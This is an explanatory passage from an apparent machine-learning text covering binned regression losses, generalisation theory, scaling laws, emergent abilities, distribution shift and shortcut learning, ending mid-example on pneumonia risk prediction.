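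Extremes remain a weak point. The AIFS models predict the positions of tropical cyclones better than the physics-based model does but make the storms too weak. In April 2025, Storm Hans brought up to 446 mm of precipitation in 24 hours to the southern Alps. Both the physics-based ensemble and AIFS ENS gave early signs of an extreme event but underestimated the peak, AIFS ENS more so. Lang and Magnusson suggest that one likely reason is its coarser grid, with points about 30 km apart instead of 9 km, and a different loss would not fix that.

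ECMWF replaced the CRPS loss with a multi-scale version when it upgraded AIFS ENS on 12 May 2026. According to ECMWF's *AIFS ENS v2*, training the upgraded model took about a week on 32 graphics processors. On 4 December 2026, ECMWF's *AIFS-SUBS* announced experimental machine-learning forecasts up to six weeks ahead.

### Turning a number into a choice among ranges

A model that predicts a single quantity can represent several possible outcomes more simply by dividing the range of values into bins and giving each bin a probability through a softmax, as in classification. For a single number, multiplying each bin's central value by its probability and adding the results gives the mean.

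The label also has to become a set of probabilities. Suppose the bins are centred on whole numbers and the label is 3.3. The obvious method gives bin 3 a probability of 1, but this rounds the label and loses the 0.3. The two-hot method splits the probability between the two nearest bins, with more going to the nearer one, so that the mean equals the label. Here bin 3 gets 0.7 and bin 4 gets 0.3, because 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 4 = 3.3.

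HL-Gauss, which Ehsan Imani and Martha White proposed in 2018, spreads the label further. It centres a bell curve on 3.3 and gives each bin the share of the curve's area within it. Bin 3, for example, gets the area between 2.5 and 3.5. The curve in the table has a standard deviation of 0.75 bin widths.

| Bin | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest bin only | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
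| Two-hot | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| HL-Gauss | 0.008 | 0.135 | 0.462 | 0.340 | 0.053 | 0.002 |

The HL-Gauss probabilities also have a mean of 3.3, but they have the advantage of carrying information about the order of the bins. Cross-entropy treats categories as unrelated, so if the label is bin 3 alone, a model that puts 10% on bin 3 has the same loss whether it puts the other 90% on bin 4 or bin 40. An HL-Gauss label gives bin 4 some probability and bin 40 almost none, so the loss is lower when the 90% is on bin 4.

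Taking the mean of the bins brings back the original problem, since a model that gives half its probability to 0 mm and half to 10 mm still has a mean of 5 mm. But the full set of probabilities remains available, so a user can also read off the chance of heavy rain. Bins have improved results even on tasks that need only the mean, so they must also help in some other way.

### Games, robots and moving labels

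The main evidence comes from reinforcement learning, where a model trains on rewards for its own actions. Many such systems contain a value function, a network that predicts the total future reward from a given move. That total is unknown in advance, so the training label is the reward just received plus the network's own estimate of the rewards that will follow. If a move earns 1 point and the network predicts 5 more from the next position, the label is about 6. If the network later raises that estimate to 8, the label for the same move becomes about 9.

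Engineers usually train value functions on squared error. Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues (2024), in *Stop Regressing*, replaced it with bins and cross-entropy in several existing systems and left the rest of each system largely unchanged. HL-Gauss gave these gains:

| Task | Compared with | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Atari video games, one game per network | Squared error | About 30% |
| Atari, many games or versions per network | Squared error | 1.8 to 2.1 times the performance |
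| The word game Wordle | Squared error | 40% |
| Simulated robot picking up kitchen objects | Squared error | 67% |
| Chess without looking ahead | Nearest bin only | 70% |

Unlike the other figures, the chess figure measures how much the gap narrowed between the network and Stockfish, the chess engine that supplied its labels. The baseline was ordinary bins, because earlier work had already found that they beat squared error on the task.

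Dividing the range into bins wasn't enough by itself. In a standard test on 60 Atari games, two-hot labels did worse than squared error, while HL-Gauss did best. In some tests, larger networks also benefited more from HL-Gauss. On versions of the game Asteroids, performance with squared error fell sharply as the network grew, but with HL-Gauss it improved slightly.

Farebrother and colleagues then tested possible explanations for the gain one at a time. Keeping the softmax and the bins but training their mean on squared error gave no gain, so cross-entropy itself mattered. In the Atari tests, the game normally ignores the player's choice and repeats the previous action 25% of the time. When the researchers turned off this randomness, HL-Gauss and squared error performed about equally well. Most of the gain also disappeared when they made the network estimate the value of a fixed way of playing,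 so that the labels no longer shifted with its changing choice of best move.

Noisy and moving labels therefore explain much of the advantage, but probably not all of it. The chess labels were fixed evaluations from Stockfish, and HL-Gauss still beat ordinary bins, probably because it keeps the exact value of each label and the order of the bins.

### Squared error and cross-entropy as training signals

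The gradients of the two losses help explain why noise matters. If a model predicts 3 and the label is 4, the gradient of the squared error is 2 × (3 − 4) = −2. If the label is a stray 50 instead, the gradient is −94, which is 47 times as large. With cross-entropy, the gradient for each bin's score is the predicted probability minus the label's probability. This difference always lies between −1 and 1, so a stray label can still mislead the model, but it can't produce an arbitrarily large gradient for any score.

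Squared error has the opposite weakness when the outputs are softmax probabilities, because it corrects confident mistakes too little. If the model gives the right category a probability p of 0.01, cross-entropy has a gradient of p − 1 = −0.99 for that category's score. If the loss is instead the squared gap between p and 1, the gradient is −2p(1 − p)², or about −0.02, which makes the correction about 50 times weaker.

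*SGD in Multiclass Logistic Regression* (Tsiolis, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analysed this effect in a simplified classification problem with many categories. With both cross-entropy and squared error, the model learned common categories first and rare ones later, but learning was slower throughout with squared error. Late in training, the remaining loss shrank in proportion to 1/t with cross-entropy and 1/√t with squared error, where t is training time. Halving the remaining loss therefore requires doubling the total training time with cross-entropy and quadrupling it with squared error.

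For ordinary regression with fixed labels, the advantage of bins seems to be real but small. *Beyond Token-level Supervision* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2025) compared types of output on 100 prediction tasks with tabular data. The typical error (the square root of the average squared error, on standardised labels) was 0.556 for models that output one number and 0.544 for models that used bins. This reduction of about 2% is far smaller than the gains in reinforcement learning, which fits the explanation based on noisy and moving labels. The models that used bins had lower squared error even though the one-number models were trained to minimise it.

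Using bins also requires choosing how many. *Decoding-based Regression* (Song and Bahri, 2025) derives the trade-off for estimating a smooth distribution. Doubling the number of bins cuts the error from coarse bins to a quarter but doubles the error from having too few examples in each. In the paper's test with 16,384 examples, the best number was about 32.

CRPS and cross-entropy are both lowest when a model gives the true probabilities, but the choice of loss still matters because a model trained on limited data doesn't learn those probabilities exactly. Landsgesell and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained models for tabular data, such as TabPFN, on different losses and found that the choice changed their performance. Training on a particular score did not always produce the best result on that score.

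### Writing a number digit by digit

A language model can predict a number by writing it one digit at a time. To predict 0.734, it first chooses 7, which narrows the range to 0.7–0.8, then 3, which narrows it to 0.73–0.74, and then 4. Choosing each digit is a classification among ten options, and three digits divide the interval from 0 to 1 into 1,000 ranges. Song and Bahri trained small networks to do this with ordinary next-token cross-entropy and found them about as accurate as networks that output a number directly.

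Digits can also cover a much wider range than bins. With extra tokens for the sign and the power of ten, the same short format can express a billionth or a billion. But one wrong token can change the answer by orders of magnitude. If a model writes 120 in 99 samples and 1.2 billion in one, the mean of the samples is about 12 million, while the median is still 120.

The main objection to this method is that cross-entropy ignores how far off a number is. If the right answer is 100, then 101 and 200 each have one wrong digit. A model that gives the right digit a probability of 10% and the wrong one 90% has a loss of 2.3 on that digit in both cases. Researchers have tried adding a penalty for the distance between digits, but Chen and colleagues found that such penalties made little consistent difference. These penalties still treat each digit separately, even though an error of 1 in the first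 digit of 100 changes the number a hundred times as much as an error of 1 in the last.

Chen and colleagues instead added a stage of reinforcement learning. The model writes several complete answers for each example, and the software converts each answer into a number and gives it a reward equal to minus its squared error. If the true value is 100, an answer of 101 gets −1 and an answer of 200 gets −10,000, before any rescaling. Training then makes the digit sequences with better rewards more likely. On the 100 tabular tasks, this reduced the typical error from 0.533 to 0.515 when they averaged many sampled answers, compared with 0.544 for bins.

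The method predicted a program's memory use less well. It ranked the programs in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.967 (1 would be perfect), but its predictions explained only about 8% of the variation in the actual amounts.

Reinforcement learning also made the models' answers too narrow. On one task, a measure of their spread fell by more than half, and Chen and colleagues warn that the resulting probabilities are poorly calibrated. The reward encourages this narrowing because it reintroduces squared error. If the outcome is equally likely to be 0 or 10, a model that answers 0 half the time and 10 the other half gets an average reward of −50, while a model that always answers 5 gets −25.

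### Which output to choose

Predicting a single number with squared error is a good choice when the goal is a mean or a total, the labels are fixed, and extreme labels are either rare or should influence the model strongly. It is also the simplest method, because it doesn't require choosing a range or a number of bins.

Bins are better when the decision depends on the chance of crossing a threshold, such as whether a river will rise above its banks, or when the labels are noisy or keep changing during training. They require a known range and enough examples to fill it. HL-Gauss is a safer way to make the labels than two-hot, which did badly on Atari. Digits suit quantities that may span many orders of magnitude, and tasks where the input is text or code that a language model already reads.

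These methods don't extend easily to many quantities that depend on one another. With ten bins for the rain in each of 100 towns, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible maps, far too many to list as categories. Predicting each town's bins separately would keep the list short but lose the fact that the storm can hit only one of the towns. GenCast and AIFS ENS generate whole maps from random noise, which can preserve the dependence between towns.

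## Why do rules fitted to past examples work on new ones?

Training compares a model only with examples whose answers are already known, and infinitely many rules fit those examples but give different predictions for new ones. For instance, if six flats of different sizes have known rents, a smooth curve can match all six and still predict any rent, even a negative one, for a seventh flat of another size. The six examples give no reason to prefer a sensible curve, so that reason has to come from something other than the examples.

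### The no-free-lunch theorem

Suppose a spam filter uses only three yes-or-no facts about each email: whether it has a link, an attachment and a known sender. That makes eight kinds of email, and 256 possible rules for sorting them into spam and not spam. If the training set covers five of the eight kinds, eight of the rules fit every example. For each missing kind, four of those eight rules classify it as spam and four as not spam. If all 256 rules were equally likely at the start, any prediction about a missing kind would be no better than a coin flip.

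David Wolpert proved in 1996 that every learning method, averaged over all possible yes-or-no tasks, is right on 50% of unseen cases. *Understanding Machine Learning*, a 2014 textbook by Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David, proves a related theorem that for every learning method there is a task on which it does badly but another method would succeed.

The averaging version of these theorems depends on an assumption that real tasks don't meet, so it is poor support for the common claim that no general-purpose learner can exist. It assumes that every labelling is equally likely, and *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) points out that this already makes the training data worthless as evidence about other cases. A list of random yes-or-no labels has less than one chance in 10²⁹ of having a description even 100 bits shorter than the list itself. But Goldblum,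 Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, used trained networks to compress the labels of real data sets and saved a great deal of space, even after counting the space for the network.

A learner therefore needs some preference among rules, and that preference has to suit the tasks it is used for. But one learner can suit more than one kind of task. Goldblum and colleagues rearranged tables of data about airline delays and advertising clicks into images, and networks designed for photographs still generalised on them.

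### A guarantee for a finite list of rules

In the classical theory, the learner prefers some rules to others by considering only those on a limited list. Suppose someone lists every rule that can be described in 20 bits before seeing any data. There are at most 2²⁰, or 1,048,576. Assume one of these rules is always right, and the learner picks any rule that fits all its training examples. How many examples does the learner need to be 95% confident that its rule is wrong on at most 5% of new cases?

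A rule that is wrong on more than 5% of cases has at most a 0.95 probability of getting one random example right, and at most a 0.95ᵐ probability of getting m independent examples all right. For 100 examples, that is about 0.6%. One such rule would rarely get all 100 right, but out of a million such rules, about 6,000 could.

The chance that at least one bad rule survives is no more than the sum of their separate chances, which is at most 1,048,576 × 0.95ᵐ. The learner needs this to be below 0.05. Solving for m, with a slight rounding up that makes the formula simpler, gives

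m ≥ (ln N + ln(1/δ)) / ε

where N is the number of rules, ε is the error allowed and δ is the chance of being misled. Here that is (13.86 + 3.00) / 0.05, so 338 examples are enough.

Sixty examples are enough only for a rule chosen in advance. The learner's rule doesn't qualify because, as Schapire and Mittal (2013) explain in *COS 511*, notes for a Princeton course, the learner picked it for fitting these examples, much like someone who picks the luckiest of a hundred coin-flipping models. Multiplying the failure probability by the number of rules accounts for that choice.

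An extra bit of description doubles the number of rules on the list but requires only 14 more examples, whereas halving the allowed error doubles the number of examples needed. If no rule on the list is perfect, a similar guarantee holds but requires more data.

The derivation doesn't require the rules to be simple or sensible. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) stress in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* that a short list of convoluted rules gets the same guarantee as a short list of simple ones.

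### VC dimension: counting labellings instead of rules

Most models have weights that can take any value, so they can represent infinitely many rules and the formula cannot be applied directly. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis solved this around 1970 by counting the different ways the rules can label a given set of examples.

The rule "a flat is affordable if its rent is below *a*" has infinitely many versions, one for each value of *a*, but together they can label four flats with different rents in only five of the 16 possible ways. They can label 100 such flats in only 101 of about 10³⁰ possible ways.

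The VC dimension is the largest number of examples that the rules can label in every possible way. It is 1 for the rent rules, because no cut-off labels the more expensive of two flats affordable and the cheaper one unaffordable. It is 2 for rules that call everything between two cut-offs affordable, and 3 for straight lines that divide points on a plane.

Beyond that number of examples, the number of labellings the rules can produce grows far more slowly than the number of all possible labellings, which doubles with each example. The guarantee then applies again, and the number of examples it requires grows roughly in proportion to the VC dimension. If the VC dimension is infinite, there is no such guarantee. Intuitively, if a set of rules could have fitted any labels, a perfect fit is no evidence that the chosen rule is right.

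The VC dimension often rises with the number of weights, but the two don't have to match. Sterkenburg and colleagues give the example of the curves sin(αx), which have one adjustable number, α, and an infinite VC dimension.

For decades, practitioners took this theory to mean that the best set of candidate rules is of intermediate size. They reasoned that too small a set contains no accurate rule, while too large a set makes overfitting (fitting accidents of the training data) likely.

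### Networks that memorised random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) gave random labels to the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. No pattern links the photographs to random labels, so a network can fit them only by memorising.

| Network | Accuracy on new photos, true labels | Accuracy on training photos, random labels | Accuracy on new photos, random labels |
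|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 85.8% | 100% | 9.8% |
| Small AlexNet | 76.1% | 99.8% | 9.9% |
| Plain network with three hidden layers | 52.4% | 100% | 10.5% |

The networks fitted the random labels almost perfectly, and training took only slightly longer than with the correct labels. On ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 categories, a network learned 95.2% of over a million random labels. The CIFAR-10 networks even fitted images of pure noise.

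This is hard to reconcile with the classical explanation. The small Inception network has 1.65 million weights, or about 53 million bits at 32 bits per weight. The formula for finite lists would require about 730 million examples, but the network had 50,000. Even if training can reach only a small part of the list of possible rules, that part is still enormous, because training found rules that fit random labels.

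Standard precautions against overfitting don't explain the result either. The Inception network classified 89.1% of new photographs correctly when it was trained with random cropping and a penalty on large weights, and 85.8% when it was trained without either. The network and training method were the same for true and random labels, so the network's capacity can't by itself explain why only the version trained on true labels generalised.

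### A preference for simple rules

The most popular answer is that networks can represent almost anything but tend to settle on simple rules when simple rules fit. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) reproduces this behavior with a polynomial that has terms up to x¹⁵⁰. The loss penalizes the coefficients of higher powers more heavily, so the model uses high powers only when lower ones fit poorly. It fits a line when the data lie on one, but it is flexible enough to fit pure noise as well.

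The classical derivation can include this kind of preference. It allowed a 5% chance of being misled and in effect divided that equally among a million rules. The shares can be unequal, as long as someone sets them before seeing the data and they total at most 5%. Rules with short descriptions can then get large shares. If a 20-bit rule fits, about 340 examples are still enough, even when the list includes infinitely many longer rules with tiny shares.

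Wilson uses a version for rules that make some mistakes:

error on new cases ≤ error on training cases + √((ln(1/P) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

Here n is the number of examples and P is the rule's share, which is roughly 2⁻ᵇ for a network that compresses to b bits. With 50,000 examples and 95% confidence, the square root is about 8 percentage points for a network that compresses to 1,000 bits. At about 144,000 bits it passes 100 points, so the bound no longer guarantees anything.

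This formula does separate the two cases in the random-label experiment. A rule that reproduces 50,000 random labels from ten categories takes about 166,000 bits to describe, which is too many for any guarantee. A network trained on the true labels can be compressed much further. Wilson cites work showing, with 95% confidence, that a network with millions of weights had an error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10.

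Sterkenburg and colleagues object that calling a network simple doesn't explain why it generalises. Simplicity depends on the language of description, since a rule with a short description in one language may have a long one in another. The formula holds for any choice of shares, but it gives a useful guarantee only if a rule with a large share happens to fit. They discuss several reasons why simple rules might fit, such as the structure of the world or the way people collect and organise data, but endorse none of them.

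This objection seems right, but Wilson's mathematics still holds. The formula explains why a compressible network that fits its training data will do well on similar cases. The compression results of Goldblum, Wilson and colleagues show that such networks can often fit real data. No theorem about learning has explained why real data have this property.

### Does the preference come from training or from the network?

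Gradient descent can favour some solutions over others even when the training objective does not. Suppose a model predicts w₁ + w₂ and the label is 2. The weights (1, 1), (2, 0) and (100, −98) all give this label exactly. If both weights start at zero, each step changes them by the same amount, so training ends at (1, 1), the solution with the smallest sum of squares. Zhang and colleagues showed that this holds for linear models in general, but their result does not cover large networks, which are not linear.

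The network's design may matter more. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) argued that far more settings of the weights produce simple functions than complicated ones. The related volume hypothesis is that most settings that fit the training data also generalise, so almost any method of finding one would work.

Researchers have tested this by drawing weights at random until a network fits the training examples. In *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (2024), networks trained by gradient descent improved as they became wider, while randomly drawn ones stayed about the same. But random drawing is so slow that the tests used very small training sets. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026), Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko used a technique from statistical physics to estimate how many weight settings reach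 each level of accuracy, with up to 600 training examples. Gradient descent's advantage over a random setting that fits the training set generally shrank as the set grew.

Both sources of the preference therefore seem to be real. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) proves, for a simplified type of network, that gradient descent is necessary to generalize when the network is wide compared with its depth, and that the volume hypothesis holds when the network is deep compared with its width.

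### Double descent

A preference for simple rules also explains why extra weights often do no harm. In 2019, Mikhail Belkin and colleagues plotted error on new cases against model size. The error first fell and then rose, as classical theory predicts. It peaked around the size at which the model could just fit every training example. Beyond that size it fell again, sometimes below its earlier minimum. This pattern is called double descent because the error falls twice.

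At the peak, the model has just enough weights to fit the data, so very few solutions are possible, and the fitted curve has to bend sharply to pass through every noisy label. For example, only one polynomial with six weights passes through a given six points. With more weights, many solutions fit, and training can find a smoother one. Wilson traces the effect back to at least 1989 and notes that it also occurs in linear models, so it isn't peculiar to modern networks.

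A perfect fit to past examples can make predictions on new ones worse. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) distinguishes benign overfitting, where the model is right almost everywhere, from tempered overfitting, where it is roughly right but the fitted noise clearly makes its predictions worse. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the labels, accuracy on new photographs fell steadily as the share of random labels rose.

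As of November 2026, no complete theory explained double descent in deep networks, according to *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026). In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) are optimistic but call present understanding "primitive". Engineers still find most training methods by trial and error. Simon and colleagues expect progress from theories that predict a network's average behaviour, as physics does for gases, rather than from worst-case guarantees.

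### Why perception suits the method

Image recognition convinced many researchers that large neural networks could work well on new examples. In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a neural network in the ImageNet competition, where programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. The right category was missing from the network's top five guesses for 15.3% of the test photographs, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. The network had about 60 million weights and only 1.2 million training photographs, so by the classical rules of thumb it should have overfitted badly.

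Rules fitted to photographs work on new ones partly because an edge or a patch of fur looks much the same wherever it appears, so what a network learns from one part of one picture is useful in millions of others. Krizhevsky's network was designed to use this regularity, applying the same small sets of weights at every position. Later networks without this constraint can learn from data to treat all positions alike, and Wilson notes that some do so more consistently than networks designed for it.

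Labels are also cheap, since most people can name a cat at a glance. And the relation between picture and label is stable: a photograph that showed a cat in 2012 still shows one. Share prices are a much worse subject, because traders who discover a pattern act on it and so change it. (Even in perception, a new camera or a new hospital can change the pictures enough to cause trouble.)

This justifies Ng's one-second rule better than speed does. If a person can answer a question at a glance from the input, the input contains enough information to answer it, and labels are easy to collect. A question that takes an hour to investigate may depend on information outside the input, and its labels may be harder to collect.

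### Scaling laws

Large language models usually train on many more tokens than they have weights, so the practical question is how quickly the loss falls as both increase. Kaplan and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), found that it falls along regular curves called power laws. Hoffmann and colleagues, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), fitted this formula for the loss on new text:

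loss = E + A / Nᵅ + B / Dᵝ

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain however large N and D were, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The A term is the loss added by having too small a model, and the B term is the loss added by having too little data. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the fitted values as A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

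Hoffmann and colleagues also trained a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives these values for Chinchilla and for larger versions:

| Weights | Tokens | Model term | Data term | Loss above E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 0.247 |
| 140 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.066 | 0.163 | 0.229 |
| 70 billion | 2.8 trillion | 0.083 | 0.134 | 0.218 |
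| 140 billion | 2.8 trillion | 0.066 | 0.134 | 0.200 |

Doubling both the model's size and the number of training tokens takes about four times as much computing and lowers the loss by 0.046. Because the loss is cross-entropy, this means that the typical probability the model gives to the right token rises by about 5%. The exponents in the loss formula are small, so halving the part of the loss that depends on the amount of data takes about 12 times as many tokens.

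The work changed how companies spent their money. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended putting most extra computing into larger models. Hoffmann and colleagues found that weights and training tokens should grow in proportion, at about 20 tokens per weight, and that most large models of the time had been trained on too little text. Developers now often use far more than 20 tokens per weight, because a small model trained for longer is cheaper to run than a larger one of similar quality.

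Like any other regression, the formula can fail outside the range of the data it was fitted to. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) reports that the original fit used over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion weights. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula's predictions got worse as the gap in computing between the fitted models and the predicted ones grew.

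Researchers disagree about why the curves are so regular. According to *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026), the usual explanation is that language follows power laws, with a few very common patterns and many rare ones, and that models learn the common ones first. Others attribute the curves to general features of training, such as the softmax. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) give strong evidence for the role of language. They used two statistics of a text collection to predict how fast the loss would fall with more data, and small language models matched the prediction closely.

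### Why a predictable loss doesn't give predictable abilities

The loss is a poor guide to what a model can do because it is an average over all tokens, most of which have nothing to do with any particular skill. Suppose one token in 10,000 depends on arithmetic, and the loss on those tokens falls from 5 to 0.1. The model has gone from very bad to good at arithmetic, but the average loss has fallen by only about 0.0005.

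*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) described abilities that were absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, and that nobody could have predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. Sceptics replied that the jumps come from how researchers score answers, which can make steady improvement look sudden. If an answer has ten tokens and all must be right, a model that gets each token right 50% of the time succeeds 0.1% of the time. At 80% per token it succeeds 11% of the time, and at 95%, 60%.

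Scoring accounts for some of the jumps, but probably not all. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) replaced right-or-wrong scores on two exam-style tests with smoother ones, and performance still began to climb only once the loss fell below a threshold. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) found that chance also matters, because models trained on the same data with the same settings could show either a jump or steady progress, depending on the random numbers used in training.

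Better methods can predict some sudden jumps in performance. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) forecast the point of rapid improvement on four supposedly emergent tasks from models that were barely better than guessing. But *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reviewed existing data and found that task performance closely followed a simple linear trend in only 39% of cases. Performance on some tasks levels off as models grow, and on a few it gets worse.

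Loss is much more closely tied to ability when models are trained on the same data. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that such models have similar abilities when their losses are equal, even if they differ in size and design. This does not hold when the training data differ, because models trained on different text can reach the same average loss while learning different things.

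## What goes wrong when the new cases differ from the training examples?

The guarantee for a finite list of rules holds because a rule that is bad on new cases would probably have got some training examples wrong. This reasoning fails if the new cases come from a different source than the training examples. A rule can then be wrong on half of the new cases and still be very likely to fit every training example.

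Suppose a model that reads road signs is wrong on 2% of daytime photographs and 40% of night-time ones. If 95% of the test photographs show daytime scenes, its error rate on the test is 3.9%. A delivery company that takes 90% of its photographs at night will see an error rate of 36.2%, even though the model is just as accurate on each kind of photograph. A larger test set from the original source would only have measured the 3.9% more precisely.

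### Three kinds of distribution shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the cases a model was trained on and the cases it is used on. The road signs are an example of covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the right answer for each input stays the same. Covariate shift does no harm if the model happens to be accurate on the new inputs.

In a label shift, the mix of categories changes. Suppose a clinic trains a model in winter, when half of its patients have flu. Fever occurs in 90% of patients with flu and 10% of the others, so a patient with fever has a 90% chance of having flu. In summer only 5% of patients have flu, and the chance for a patient with fever drops to 32%, but the model still outputs 90%. Anyone who knows the new mix can correct this without retraining. For a patient with fever, the winter odds of flu were 9 to 1. Flu is 19 times rarer in summer relative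 to everything else, so the odds become 9 to 19, or 32%.

The third kind is concept drift, a change in the relation between inputs and labels. If rents near Beihang University rise by 20%, a flat of 50 square metres will rent for about 5,230 yuan, but the line fitted to the old rents will still predict 4,360. Concept drift is the hardest kind to notice because the flats look the same as before. A company that monitors only its model's inputs will not detect the change until it collects new labels.

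### The ImageNet retest

A shift too subtle for people to notice can still make a model much less accurate. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built a new test set of 10,000 photographs by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. They took photographs from the same website and a similar period, and gave online workers the original labelling instructions. Models scored about 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new test set than on the original, and the best model's accuracy fell from 83% to 72%.

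They divided the change in error into three parts:

- the old source's true error minus the error on the old test set
- the new source's true error minus the old source's true error
- the error on the new test set minus the new source's true error

With 10,000 photographs, sampling luck shifts accuracy by about one point either way. If years of tuning had adapted the models to the old test set, the newest models should have lost the most accuracy, but they lost slightly less than older ones, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. That leaves the distribution shift. Recht and colleagues recovered almost the original accuracies by choosing only the easiest of their candidate photographs, so the new test set was probably just a little harder.

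The result is a reason not to treat 83% as a fixed property of a model. It gives more support to using benchmarks to choose between models, since the model that did better on the old test nearly always did better on the new one.

Current vision models still lose accuracy on the retest, but less. Most are encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of numbers on which engineers can train a small classifier. *DINOv3* (2025) reports results for three of the strongest, each with a classifier trained on ImageNet:

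| Model | Original test | Retest | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model in the 2019 study | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |
| SigLIP 2 | 89.1% | 81.6% | 7.5 |
| Perception Encoder | 89.3% | 81.6% | 7.7 |
| DINOv3 | 88.4% | 81.4% | 7.0 |

The old trend explains some of this improvement, because better models already lost less in 2019. But extending the line that Recht and colleagues fitted gives only about 79% on the retest for a model that scores 89.3% on the original, so the newer models also did better than the trend. They do well on harder tests too. *Perception Encoder* (2025) describes a version with no ImageNet-specific training, which matches photographs to written category names. It scores 85.4% on the original test and 80.2% on the retest. It scores 92.6% on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen for their difficulty, though with fewer categories to choose from. In *IronViT* (2026),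 which compared encoders by their average score on ImageNet and four shifted versions of it, Perception Encoder and SigLIP 2 still did best.

High scores on old tests may partly reflect models' familiarity with the kinds of images used. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C* that a standard robustness test adds blur and noise to photographs, and that models trained on the web have already seen plenty of photographs like these. So they invented six stranger distortions, such as rebuilding a photograph from small unrelated pictures or breaking it into bent vertical lines. Average accuracy was much lower than on the older test, and it varied widely among the 58 models. But the distortions were also hard for the 19 people who took the test, and the best models matched or beat the best human participants.

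General-purpose models show a similar gap on visual puzzles. *AdaLoop* (2026) used a benchmark with two sets of test puzzles, only one of which resembles the benchmark's training puzzles. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 92.6% of the similar set and 80.6% of the other, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon solved 87.6% and 73.0%. Neither model had trained on the benchmark's puzzles, so they may have scored lower on the second set because it is harder, rather than because it is less familiar.

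### Shortcut learning

Training rewards any feature that predicts the label, whether or not it has anything to do with what the label means. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, call this shortcut learning and argue that it underlies many of deep learning's failures. They suggest that animals and people may do it too. A familiar example is the background behind an animal. *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022) cites 2018 work by Beery and colleagues in which networks gave different answers for the same object in different surroundings. (Language models can also learn shortcuts when they train on the next token.)

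The table uses invented numbers to show why training can favor a shortcut. One rule uses only the background, and classifies everything on grass as a cow and everything on sand as a camel. The other uses the animal's shape.

| Photographs | Number | Background rule | Shape rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cows on grass | 475 | 100% | 90% |
| Camels on sand | 475 | 100% | 90% |
| Cows on sand | 25 | 0% | 90% |
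| Camels on grass | 25 | 0% | 90% |
| All | 1,000 | 95% | 90% |

The background rule gets every atypical photograph wrong but still has the higher overall accuracy. It would also score higher on a test set from the same source. Its weakness shows only when someone reports accuracy separately for each group or uses the model on photographs of cows on a beach.

One remedy is to give the rare groups more weight. If each atypical photograph counts 19 times, the four groups have equal weight, and the background rule's accuracy falls to 50%, below that of the shape rule. A related remedy is to train the model to do as well as possible on whichever group it currently does worst on. Both require someone to suspect the shortcut and record the background of each photograph. A large network could also memorise the 50 atypical photographs, as networks memorised random labels, and keep using the background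 for everything else.

More varied data can remove a shortcut that nobody has thought of. If the training set has cows in barns, in snow and on trucks, the model can no longer rely on grass to recognize a cow. The new examples have to break the link between cows and grass, though, and another million cows on grass would only strengthen it. In *Perception Encoder*, further training on 22 million captioned videos raised a model's accuracy by just 0.2 points on ordinary ImageNet, but by 1.4 points on ImageNet-A and 1.1 points on ObjectNet, another difficult test.

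This is evidence that variety helps most on unusual cases, but not that it beats reweighting, which the comparison did not include. The choice between variety and reweighting often depends on whether anyone knows what the shortcut is. A hospital that knows its X-ray machines leave different marks on the images can balance its data by machine. A company that trains on billions of web images can't list all the shortcuts in them.

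### Acting on a prediction

A pattern can be real and still mislead anyone who acts on it. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues describe a large project from the mid-1990s that tested whether machine learning could predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate method. In one set of patients, if you picked one who died and one who survived, a network gave the first a higher risk 86% of the time, compared with 77% for logistic regression.

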